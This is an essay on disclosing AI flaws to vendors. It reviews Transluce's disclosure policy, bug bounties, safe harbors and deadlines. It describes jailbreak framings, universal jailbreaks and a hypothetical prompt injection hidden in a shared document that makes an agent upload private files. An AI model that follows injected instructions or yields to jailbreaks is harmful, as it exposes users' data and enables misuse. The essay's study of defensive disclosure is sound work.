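*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The successful prompts presented harmful requests as, for example, academic work or part of a simulation. Other researchers had already described such framings, so Owiredu-Ashley concluded that there was no new technical vulnerability to report and did not notify the companies before publication. But the paper withholds the exact prompts because they might help attackers. If the wording is useful to an attacker who already knows the general technique, it is probably useful to the vendor too.

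Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, also chose not to notify vendors before submission, and gave three reasons. They took the harmful requests from public benchmarks that vendors already know, built their attacks from published techniques, and did not release their full collection of successful prompts.

None of these is a strong reason for leaving the vendors out. A vendor can learn from a benchmark what people might ask for, but not which prompts its latest model will answer. Citing the published techniques has the same limitation. Keeping the prompts private gives attackers less help, but it also withholds the prompts from the vendor. Besides, Alotaibi and Ahmed released the software that generates the prompts, so anyone can build a new collection.

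Alotaibi and Ahmed offer to send any affected vendor the successful attacks, the model versions, the test dates and the settings needed to reproduce the results. But the vendor has to notice the paper and ask for this material, which the researchers could have sent unprompted. They say they intend to notify vendors before submission in future if they find attack structures that nobody has reported.

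Known techniques can still produce failures that the vendor doesn't know about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describe research by one of them that combined simple techniques that were already public. They report that it found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models.

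Vendors also train their models against published attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues found that the strongest models now resist most of them. When an old technique still works on a current model, the vendor may well think it has already fixed the problem.

The age of a technique is a better reason to avoid a long embargo than to skip notifying the vendor. Attackers can already read about an old technique, so keeping the general idea private for two more months protects few people. But its age justifies skipping notification only if the researcher knows that the vendor has already seen this failure in this model.

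### Flaws that no patch removes

Some vulnerabilities in AI software have ordinary fixes, but flaws in the model itself often don't. Lent and colleagues mention a fixable vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models, that could let an attacker run their own code on somebody else's computer.

Their example of such a flaw comes from LAION-5B, a huge public dataset for training image models, which researchers found contained child sexual abuse material. The dataset's creators took it offline, but other developers had already trained models on it. Those developers had to decide whether to retrain their models or accept the risk that the models would produce illegal material. They could decide only once they knew about the problem, which is a good reason to tell a vendor about a flaw even if it has no patch.

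Some vendors doubt that reports of this kind are useful. Piao and colleagues' study of disclosure policies takes its title from the view that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, and write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

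Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how many reported jailbreaks vendors have fixed. But the dispute over Claude Fable 5 supports their argument, because Anthropic had a filter for the reported technique within three weeks, though it also affected some harmless requests. Google could still be right that making a model resist every jailbreak will take years, but a researcher reporting one jailbreak only needs the vendor to make that jailbreak harder to use.

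### Flaws shared by many models

Language technology researchers feel pressure to test their methods on more and more models. Lent and colleagues point out that testing more models mostly takes extra computing power, whereas telling vendors takes personal correspondence, which is harder to scale.

Notifying a handful of vendors is clearly manageable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* that they sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January, before submitting their paper. The disclosure process was still under way when they submitted, so their statement is evidence that researchers can notify four vendors, but not that the reports led to a fix.

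*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from by-products of communication, such as the size and timing of encrypted messages. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. By then OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed fixes, some of the other providers had declined to, and several had never replied.

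For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of prompt injection in AI agents that handle email, the researchers contacted 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the problem. If each report had taken an hour (an invented figure), reporting to all of them would have taken less than nine working days, which is significant but small for a study that tests dozens of products. All four vendors of frameworks, the toolkits that other developers use to build agents, acknowledged the problem, compared with 18 of the 63 vendors of finished applications. The sample is small, but a researcher with limited time should probably contact framework vendors first, because a fix there may protect many applications.

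The argument for publishing is stronger when nobody can list the affected vendors, as with CERT/CC's notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent. The researcher can tell the largest vendors, but has to publish to reach the rest.

### Worry that someone else will publish first

AI research moves quickly, so a researcher who waits to publish may lose credit for a discovery. Users may also be better off if the first public account comes from someone who has thought about how to limit the harm. These are reasons to keep an embargo short, but the researcher can still tell the vendor immediately.

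The vendor needs the warning sooner if somebody else is close to the same discovery, which is partly why USENIX wants researchers to disclose early. Even a fairly high risk that someone else will publish first leaves the vendor with useful time. For example, if a rival has a 1% chance of publishing on any given day, there is about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that the rival won't publish within 30 days.

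Publishing without warning the vendor can also cause harm. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. This figure covers only widely exploited vulnerabilities, so it is weak evidence of the risk from a typical flaw. But it suggests that vendors have almost no time to react once the worst flaws are public.

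Submitting a paper also reveals the flaw to strangers. In another of Kohno and colleagues' thought experiments, a reviewer who works for a software company receives an anonymous paper about a severe vulnerability in software the company supports. Warning the company would protect users but break the confidentiality of peer review. Lent and colleagues note that the researchers who submitted the paper might have spared the reviewer this choice by planning from the start to tell the vendor.

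An emergency could justify publishing immediately. For example, if criminals are already stealing files through an AI agent, users may need to disconnect it the same day. The researcher can publish the warning and send the vendor the technical details at the same time.

### A practice the field never taught

Researchers in computer security and language technology developed their ethical customs separately. According to Lent and colleagues, language researchers have traditionally worried about issues such as fair pay for data labelers, social bias and misinformation. These problems are serious, but they seldom involve a criminal using a paper's method the day after reading it. Security researchers also have more to gain from disclosure, because vendors pay bounties and publish rankings that bring prestige, while a language researcher can spend a week writing to vendors and get no professional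 credit.

This probably explains much of the lack of discussion of disclosure in older papers, since the researchers may never have considered the question. It is a weak excuse for researchers who know the practice. Three 2026 papers, by Owiredu-Ashley, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, and by Wang and colleagues, include a statement on disclosure. They are too few to establish a trend, but readers can challenge their statements. Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers explain their disclosure decision in the paper, even if they decide not to contact anyone.

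### Transluce's policy as a decision procedure

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, that covers both flaws that resemble ordinary software vulnerabilities and flaws that don't. Transluce designed it to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Under that requirement, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find.

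The policy amounts to roughly these questions:

1. Is the flaw new?
2. Can someone else reproduce it, and would most people agree that the behaviour is clearly undesirable?
3. Could malicious people soon use it to cause concrete harm, and would it meaningfully increase what they can do?
4. Is there a specific technical fix that the vendor could feasibly make?

If the answer to all four is yes, Transluce treats the flaw as a security vulnerability. It will generally tell the vendor first and then the public, normally within 60 days. If the flaw might affect other systems, it may tell their vendors too.

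A new flaw that fails any of the other three tests will usually count as a behavioural flaw. Transluce puts most safeguard weaknesses in this category, along with problems such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech. It decides case by case whether to give the vendor advance notice, based on whether a fix is feasible, whether the vendor is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether keeping the flaw private during that period would make the public safer.

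The categories do not rank flaws by seriousness. Transluce lists the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioural flaw, although few harms are worse. A chatbot that does this can hurt a child without any outside attacker, so keeping the flaw secret protects nobody, and parents urgently need to know about it.

Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but its definition requires a specific and feasible fix, and Google would say that jailbreaks often have none. Most universal jailbreaks on hosted models fit the definition if a filter counts as a fix, but hardly any do if only a lasting repair to the model counts. Counting a filter is the more sensible reading, since Transluce would otherwise have had little reason to name universal jailbreaks.

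Transluce also allows itself five exceptions, two of which affect whether the vendor gets advance notice. It may skip the notice if a vendor has a record of retaliating against researchers, or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor (a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith). If Transluce has signed a confidentiality agreement to get special access to a model, it promises to follow the spirit of its own policy as far as the agreement allows.

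The other three mainly limit what Transluce reveals. It may withhold details that would help attackers more than defenders, such as instructions for chemical weapons, especially if the model is open-weight and nobody can patch it. It may hold back some attack prompts to test later whether the vendor fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published examples. It may also remove personal information.

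The exception for uncooperative vendors is understandable, because a researcher who fears a lawsuit has good reason not to write to the company. But publishing without warning exposes the company's customers, who had no say in its legal policy. Sending the report through a coordinator such as CERT/CC may protect both the researcher and the customers.

Much of the policy depends on Transluce's judgement, so its independence matters. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard has large gaps on independence. For example, its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and the standard can't deal with the pressure on an evaluator who hopes a vendor will grant access again. These criticisms concern conflicts of interest rather than disclosure, and they aren't evidence that Transluce has favoured anyone.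 But an evaluator who wants future access could find it convenient to decide that a flaw calls for long private notice. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make this easier to detect.

### When publishing straight away helps users

Transluce allows that public knowledge of a flaw can sometimes "help consumers pick safer products" without meaningfully helping attackers. Suppose a chatbot tends to agree with users who want to stop taking their medication, and nobody knows how to train this out of it. If the researcher tells only the vendor and waits two months, people will keep choosing the chatbot without knowing about the problem, whereas publishing will lead some of them to switch to a safer product or stop asking it for medical advice.

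A vendor can do a lot about a flaw without repairing the model. It could add a filter that detects conversations about medication, have staff monitor a sample of them, or display a warning. This is a good reason to tell the vendor about flaws that have no proper fix, but a weaker reason to delay publication, because the vendor could start work on the filter just as soon if it learned of the flaw on publication day.

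A simple calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Let a be the harm per day while the flaw is private, b the harm per day once it is public, and m the number of days the vendor needs to add a filter. If the researcher publishes immediately, the total harm before the filter is in place is m × b. If the researcher tells the vendor and waits for the filter, it is m × a. Waiting therefore prevents this much harm:

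m × (b − a)

To use invented figures, suppose the filter takes 30 days and the chatbot harms ten people a day while the flaw is private, but seven a day once some users have read about it. Waiting for the filter would then harm 90 more people than publishing immediately. A universal jailbreak could have the opposite result. If criminals harmed two people a day while few of them knew the prompt and 20 a day after publication, waiting would spare 540 people.

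The calculation assumes that the vendor works equally fast whether or not the flaw is public. Publicity may make it work faster, as Arora and colleagues found for ordinary software, which counts against waiting. A vendor that hears first may also spot a mistake in the research, which counts in favour of a few days' notice even for the chatbot. The most important question is still whether publication would increase or reduce the daily harm. Publication will usually increase harm that requires an attacker to act and reduce harm that the product causes in normal use.

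### Three invented findings

The following cases apply Transluce's policy to flaws that a researcher might plausibly find.

A doctoral student trains a small spam classifier on a public dataset from the 2000s. She finds that replacing certain letters with look-alikes from another alphabet gets nearly any message past it. The attack is reproducible, but it can't lead to concrete harm because nobody uses the classifier. There is also no vendor to notify, so she can publish immediately.

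Before doing so, she sends ten altered messages to her own accounts with two email providers. If both providers block all ten, she has some evidence that the attack doesn't matter in practice, and she should report the result in the paper. If one provider lets eight through, she has found a flaw in a product that people use. The provider could apply a specific, simple fix by converting the unusual letters back to ordinary ones before filtering the message. If the flaw is new, she should tell that provider before publishing, even though the rest of her paper concerns a model that only she has used.

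A team finds a universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets three vendors' hosted models to answer 80 of 100 forbidden requests, including several about biological weapons. A specialist confirms that some answers would help someone who could not have found the information elsewhere. Because the prompt combines two published techniques, the team might be tempted to reason as Owiredu-Ashley did and notify nobody.

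Transluce doesn't define "novel", but the combination is new and the vendors evidently haven't blocked it. Malicious people could use the prompt soon, and each vendor could train a filter on examples of it, so the team should send all three vendors the full prompt and wait before publishing. If one vendor says it can't fix the problem, the team should ask about filters and account monitoring before accepting that answer.

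Suppose the prompt also works on an open-weight model. The team can tell that model's developer, who may be able to make the next version more resistant. But people would still be using old copies, so no embargo would be long enough to make the prompt safe to publish. The team could describe the weakness in general terms and withhold the prompt under Transluce's exception for dangerous information.

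A researcher hides a one-line prompt injection in a shared document. When someone asks an AI agent to summarise the document, the agent uploads files from that person's private folder to an outside address. The attack works in 6 of 20 attempts on the real product with its confirmation steps switched on.

This is a security vulnerability under Transluce's policy because it breaks the confidentiality of users' files. The finding that this agent will leak private files through this route is new, even though researchers have known about prompt injection for years. The vendor probably can't train the model to ignore every hidden instruction, but it can stop the agent from uploading files to an address the user hasn't approved. The researcher should tell the vendor before publishing, and also tell the framework's vendor if the weakness comes from a framework the agent is built on.

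The decision is harder if the notice period ends and the vendor has done nothing. Publishing would inform attackers, but it would also give users a reason to disconnect the agent from their files. The researchers who contacted 67 vendors for *Your Mailbox Is Mine* had this problem. Their reports had led to 16 CVE identifiers, but those vulnerabilities were still unfixed at publication. They published the study but left out the identifiers so that attackers could not use them to find unpatched products.

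## Finding whom to tell, and legal protection for the researcher

A researcher who decides to report a flaw has to find someone to send it to. More than a third of AI vendors offer no way to report a vulnerability. Few vendors have policies that mention jailbreaks, and most of those policies exclude them. The researcher may also have broken the vendor's terms of service while testing, and would be identifying themselves to the vendor by sending a report.

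### Looking for a recipient

If a researcher finds that an instruction hidden in a shared document can make an AI agent upload private files, the best company to tell first is the one that sells the agent, because it can block such uploads whichever model the agent uses. The researcher can check the company's website for a disclosure policy, which explains what reports the company accepts and how to send them. Some sites also have a file called security.txt that gives a security contact.

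If the website has neither, the company may have a page on a bug bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which pass reports to vendors. Piao and colleagues report that both platforms have added categories for language-model flaws to their forms. A researcher can therefore report such a flaw even if the vendor's policy doesn't mention AI, although the vendor may reject the report.

Some vendors have a separate mailbox or form for unsafe model behaviour. The security address is the better choice for the agent that uploads files, because theft of a customer's files is a security problem whatever caused it. A report about a chatbot that encourages people to stop taking their medication should go to the safety mailbox.

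The agent may also run on another company's model, and users often can't tell which one. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model provider or tell researchers which AI services they depend on. Until vendors do so, the researcher can try the same document on the assistants that the large model providers sell. If the hidden instruction works on one of them, the researcher should also report it to that assistant's provider.

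Sometimes the products share a standard instead of a model. In November 2026 the security company Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that one of the affected products came from Amazon Web Services. Anthropic can't patch Amazon's software, so researchers need to report flaws to each product's maker separately.

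Failing all of these, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

### What vendors accept

Piao and colleagues did much the same search for 264 AI vendors, taken from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for security.txt files and pages on three bounty platforms, and searched the web for other channels. For 96 vendors (36%), they found no channel, not even an email address. They acknowledge that they may have missed some, but expect that a researcher trying to report a flaw would have had the same difficulty. Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address.

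Researchers can reach most of the best-known companies. Only 8% of model providers had no channel for reporting flaws, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to access than a public chatbot, so the missing channels may matter less.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The others may still accept reports about AI. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Seven vendors refused AI reports outright. Tripadvisor was the first vendor in the study to mention AI, when it excluded AI from its bounty in 2018. The digital bank Nubank described its exclusion as temporary.

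The policies that named particular kinds of flaw treated them very differently:

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

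These counts are small, but vendors nearly always accept a flaw defined by the security goal it breaks, and are less consistent when the policy names a technique. The same finding could fit two rows of the table, depending on its title. "Prompt injection in document summaries" might fall under an excluded category, while "A shared document can make the agent send private files to a stranger" describes unauthorised access to data, which no vendor excluded. The researcher should therefore put the consequence in the title and explain the technique in the body of the report.

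Vendors most often excluded AI flaws on the grounds that the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said researchers could not reproduce the behaviour reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the "user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

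Google's point about the session overlooks victims outside it. The reproducibility objection is weaker still, because a vendor that requires the same result every time will reject reports of attacks that succeed often enough to be dangerous.

Eight vendors, including Dropbox, GitHub and, at the time, OpenAI, excluded AI issues from their bounties but accepted reports of them through an unpaid form or mailbox. Of the 33 programmes for which Piao and colleagues found public reward information, 20 paid for AI flaws on the same scale as other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

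### The rules at four large vendors

Large vendors change these policies quickly. In the policy version that Piao and colleagues collected, OpenAI argued that model security issues were unsuitable for bug bounties because it couldn't fix them directly. In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers some of them (OpenAI, 2026). The program accepts prompt injections that make a user's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful, and flaws that expose confidential information about a model's reasoning. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

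OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. This saves its staff from checking flukes, but the threshold is far too high as a measure of danger. If the hidden instruction in the shared document worked in 6 of 20 attempts, it would fall short, but it would still steal files from about 300 of every 1,000 users whose agents read the document. The threshold also gives the researcher a reason to spend weeks improving the attack before telling anyone. It would be better to send the report straight away, even though it might earn nothing.

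OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated their jailbreak rewards on biological weapons. OpenAI (2026) runs a private programme for universal jailbreaks and in July raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's similar *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000. Participants have to apply, and Anthropic gives those it accepts free access to a model for testing.

Anthropic also requires participants in the programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not publish any jailbreak from the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even after it has been fixed, so joining may not suit an academic who needs to publish. For ordinary security vulnerabilities, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, according to the terms quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

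A researcher who doesn't want to join the programme can use the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, which also takes universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened another programme, on HackerOne, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. In May, Anthropic moved reports of ordinary security flaws to its main bug bounty and closed the old page to new submissions (Anthropic, 2026).

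| Channel | What it takes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injections and other misuse of agents, leaked company secrets | Prompt injections must work at least half the time |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal biological jailbreaks | Private programme |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
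| Anthropic's public form | Universal biological jailbreaks | No application |
| Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that help with hacking | Must concern Fable 5 |

A jailbreak that produces convincing fraud letters fits none of these. The researcher would have to use a general mailbox or feedback form.

In 2025, Google and Microsoft were among the nine vendors that gave researchers the most help with AI reports. Google had a separate reward programme for abuse risks, but it rejected jailbreaks. Microsoft published a table of severity ratings for AI flaws and updated its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to revise its rewards. OpenAI reversed part of its position within months, so a researcher should read Google's or Microsoft's current rules before relying on the ones described here.

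### One jailbreak sent to three companies

General mailboxes and feedback forms don't always reach someone who can help. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) describes trying to report a jailbreak to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publication.

Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback. Finding no other way to report a jailbreak, Rivasseau collected safety researchers' email addresses from Anthropic's papers and wrote to them. One answered, took a detailed report and promised to pass it to the relevant teams.

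OpenAI replied within days to a report sent through its content form on 20 May. Its support staff accepted a full transcript of the attack and said they had forwarded it to the responsible teams. Rivasseau sent Google two reports on the same day, with screenshots, through the feedback tool inside Gemini, and received no reply.

Three attempts by one person are too few to rank the companies. The channels also differed. A chatbot's built-in feedback tool presumably collects complaints from very many ordinary users, so a serious report is easy to miss there. Anthropic's form for biological jailbreaks might have suited part of the finding, and its HackerOne programme for hacking jailbreaks did not yet exist. But Rivasseau looked for a suitable channel and did not find one, so a vendor with several narrow channels should at least list them all on one page.

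At Anthropic, writing to staff worked because one of them happened to be helpful. Contacting employees is a sensible last resort, but the researcher should first send a short message that leaves out the attack and asks where to send the details. An employee's inbox may not be secure, and the employee may have left the company.

### Flaws that affect several vendors

When a flaw affects several companies' AI systems, a researcher who reports it to only one company may leave the others' users exposed. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises proposals for dealing with this problem that they and 32 co-authors published in 2025. The group included specialists in machine learning, security, law and social science.

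They propose a standard flaw report that would identify the system, give the times of the tests, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the behaviour violates. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the report should also say how often the bad outputs occur. For the agent that uploads files, the report would include "6 of 20 attempts", the product's name, the times of the tests, the document and the hidden instruction. With a standard format, the researcher could send the same report to several vendors, and each could use it to check whether its own product is affected.

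They also want vendors to set up "flaw bounties" that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report anonymously through an interface the vendor provides and still answer questions while the vendor reproduced and fixed the flaw. An ordinary company email address is a poor substitute because it neither helps the vendor sort reports nor protects the sender's identity.

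The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would send one report to the centre, which would pass it to everyone who could help, such as the suppliers of training data and the developers of affected systems. The centre could also compile a list of which products use which models, which an individual researcher usually can't do.

But a centre would also hold a collection of working attacks on flaws that vendors had not yet fixed, which would make it a target for thieves. Each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak, and Longpre and Appel acknowledge that reporting a flaw before it is fixed is riskier when many models share it. The centre would need to limit who received the full attack. For example, it could send working prompts only to vendors that can block them and a general description to everybody else.

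Some of these ideas have already been partly put into practice. Mozilla founded 0DIN, a bounty network for flaws in generative AI, in 2024. One of its entries, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Technical Field Guide" Tactic*, covers models from companies including Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek and Meta. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts some problems that are not security vulnerabilities, as a flaw bounty would, but it excludes jailbreaks, which makes it much narrower than the proposal.

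CERT/CC already does some of what the proposed centre would do. In CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), it describes two jailbreaks that different people had reported. One asks a model to imagine a story within a story, and the other asks it how it should not answer a question. Nearly identical wording worked on products from up to eight companies. CERT/CC lists seven vendors that it notified:

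| Vendor | Date notified | Days before publication on 25 April |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X | 8 April | 17 |

Two individuals reached seven companies through a coordinator, which shows that a coordinator can handle a jailbreak affecting several vendors. But X got only about a third as much warning as OpenAI, perhaps because CERT/CC learned later that X's chatbot was affected or had trouble finding a contact. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't give the date Microsoft was notified.

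The only vendor statement in the notice comes from DeepSeek, which called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's design. A coordinator that delivers a report can't make the vendor agree that the behaviour is a vulnerability.

### Terms of service, computer-fraud law and copyright

Testing an AI product can get a researcher into trouble before they have anything to report. Longpre and Appel point out that vendors' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". If a vendor reads these terms broadly, a researcher who writes a script to send 500 test prompts could be in breach. A jailbreak test may also violate the vendor's content rules, because the researcher has to ask for something the model should refuse.

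The simplest penalty is an account ban, which a vendor can impose without going to court. A banned researcher who studies that vendor's models can't continue the experiment or check whether a fix works. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. Reporting a flaw under one's own name may increase this risk, because the vendor then learns who sent a few hundred odd prompts it might not have noticed among millions of others.

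Prosecution is less likely but much more serious. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people under this act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy gave researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who hides an instruction in a document to test whether an agent leaks files is plainly looking for a security flaw, but it is less clear that asking a chatbot 1,000 medical questions to see how often it gives dangerous advice counts as security research. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI but had received no further guidance by January 2026.

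The policy also restrains only prosecutors, so a company can still sue. It might also bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Act could apply to a researcher who bypasses such a measure to examine a product's software, but it applies less obviously to typing prompts into a chatbot.

### What safe harbors cover

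A vendor can remove much of this uncertainty by offering researchers a safe harbor. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI offered one, as did 18% of the others. By those percentages, roughly 54 of the 264 vendors, or about one in five, offered a safe harbor.

The difference doesn't mean that vendors adopted safe harbors because of AI, since policies that mentioned AI were more complete in almost every respect. For example, 65% of them committed the vendor to a response time, compared with 31% of the others. Companies with experienced security teams probably write longer policies and are more likely to cover both AI and safe harbors. Piao and colleagues also identified safe harbors mainly by their headings, so they may have missed promises in the middle of other text.

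A safe harbor that covers only research within the policy's scope may not protect a researcher who tests jailbreaks if the policy excludes them. A policy can also restrict how researchers test. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy limits them to the actions "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. One successful attempt is often enough for an ordinary software bug, but estimating how often a prompt injection works requires many attempts. Vendors that want a success rate should say explicitly that they allow repeated attempts.

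In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise for AI research, modelled on its 2022 promise for ordinary security research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, and to exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if somebody else makes a claim over research it authorised. Companies can show on their HackerOne pages that they have adopted the promise, so a researcher can check before starting. This is a clear improvement on a policy written for ordinary software, but it is voluntary, and HackerOne sells the services companies would use to receive the reports.

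The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a small firm adopts it and sells an email assistant that runs on a large provider's model, a researcher who tests the assistant has the firm's permission but not necessarily the provider's. The firm's offer of support would help if the provider complained, but the firm couldn't force the provider to restore the researcher's account. The researcher should look for a safe harbor from both companies before testing, especially if the test involves thousands of requests.

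No safe harbor covers everything a researcher might do. HackerOne excludes research done for extortion, such as threatening to publish a jailbreak unless the vendor pays. It advises researchers to ask about borderline cases in advance. Emailing the vendor a short description of the planned test and getting a written reply is worthwhile even where a policy seems clear.

New state laws have not filled the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills, four of them enacted, from seven US states. The bills created no offence for researchers, but they also gave no safe harbor to people who use AI models in authorised security tests. The review covers research done with AI rather than research that attacks AI, but lawmakers who had security researchers in mind could have protected both groups.

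### Whether legal fear stops people from reporting

Longpre and Appel write that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected companies. They blame a lack of legal protection and reporting channels. They know the field well, but their article gives no count of unreported flaws and doesn't separate the two causes. Klyman and colleagues make a similar argument about account bans. Both groups were campaigning for safe harbors, as was HackerOne.

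Researchers who explain in print why they did not notify a vendor tend to give reasons other than fear of lawsuits or bans. Owiredu-Ashley and the team of Alotaibi and Ahmed pointed to techniques that were already public, and neither mentioned such a fear. Rivasseau went to considerable trouble to reach three companies uninvited. Fear of the law is therefore unlikely to explain most of the missing disclosures in published papers, especially since many of those papers describe attacks on models that had no obvious vendor to tell.

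However, published papers are a poor place to look for researchers who fear legal action. Anyone who names a company's product in a public paper has already accepted most of the legal risk, and reporting the flaw privately beforehand adds little more. Transluce's exception for vendors that retaliate suggests that some evaluators worry about this risk. Piao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which academics met hostility when they reported ordinary vulnerabilities.

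The size of the effect is unknown. It is probably larger for independent researchers, who have no university lawyers, and for people whose jobs depend on access to a particular model. Some of them may avoid testing commercial products and attack an open-weight model on their own computers instead. A count of unreported flaws would not reflect this avoidance, because these researchers never looked for flaws in the products most people use.

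## Setting a deadline and checking the fix

A researcher who reports a flaw privately should tell the vendor in the first message when they plan to publish. The deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw but stops it from putting off the work indefinitely. The length is hard to choose because someone else may find the flaw while the vendor is working on it, but publishing before the fix reveals it to every attacker at once.

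When the vendor announces a fix, the researcher has to check it. If the flaw is in a model, one failed attempt at the attack is not enough to confirm the fix.

### Shorter deadlines for ordinary software

Google's Project Zero team made 90 days the best-known deadline, and in 2021 it added a grace period. If a vendor fixed a flaw within the 90 days, Project Zero allowed another 30 days for users to install the fix (Willis, 2025).

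Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it now publishes the details on day 90, regardless of when or whether the vendor patches the flaw. It plans to shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It allows exceptions when publication would probably cause very widespread harm that a delay would help prevent, but it has granted only five in 12 years.

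Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in open-source software, announced a similar change three days after Project Zero. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity, and to 45 for all others, starting with flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. If nobody answers a report within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The company will also agree on a slower schedule for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

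These deadlines apply to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. A separate policy generally covers outsiders' reports about Anthropic's own products, so a researcher who has jailbroken Claude can't cite the 30 days as a promise. The researcher could still argue that if Anthropic gives volunteer programmers 30 days, it should accept the same deadline, although Anthropic could reply that models are harder to repair.

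Transluce set its 60-day limit specifically for AI systems and extends it only by agreement with a developer that is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

| | Flaws covered | Days from report to publication | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Google's and other companies' software | 90, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 7 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Other people's software | 30 if high or critical, otherwise 45 | 7 |
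| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in publicly available AI systems | Up to 60 | No separate period |

### The risk that somebody else finds the flaw

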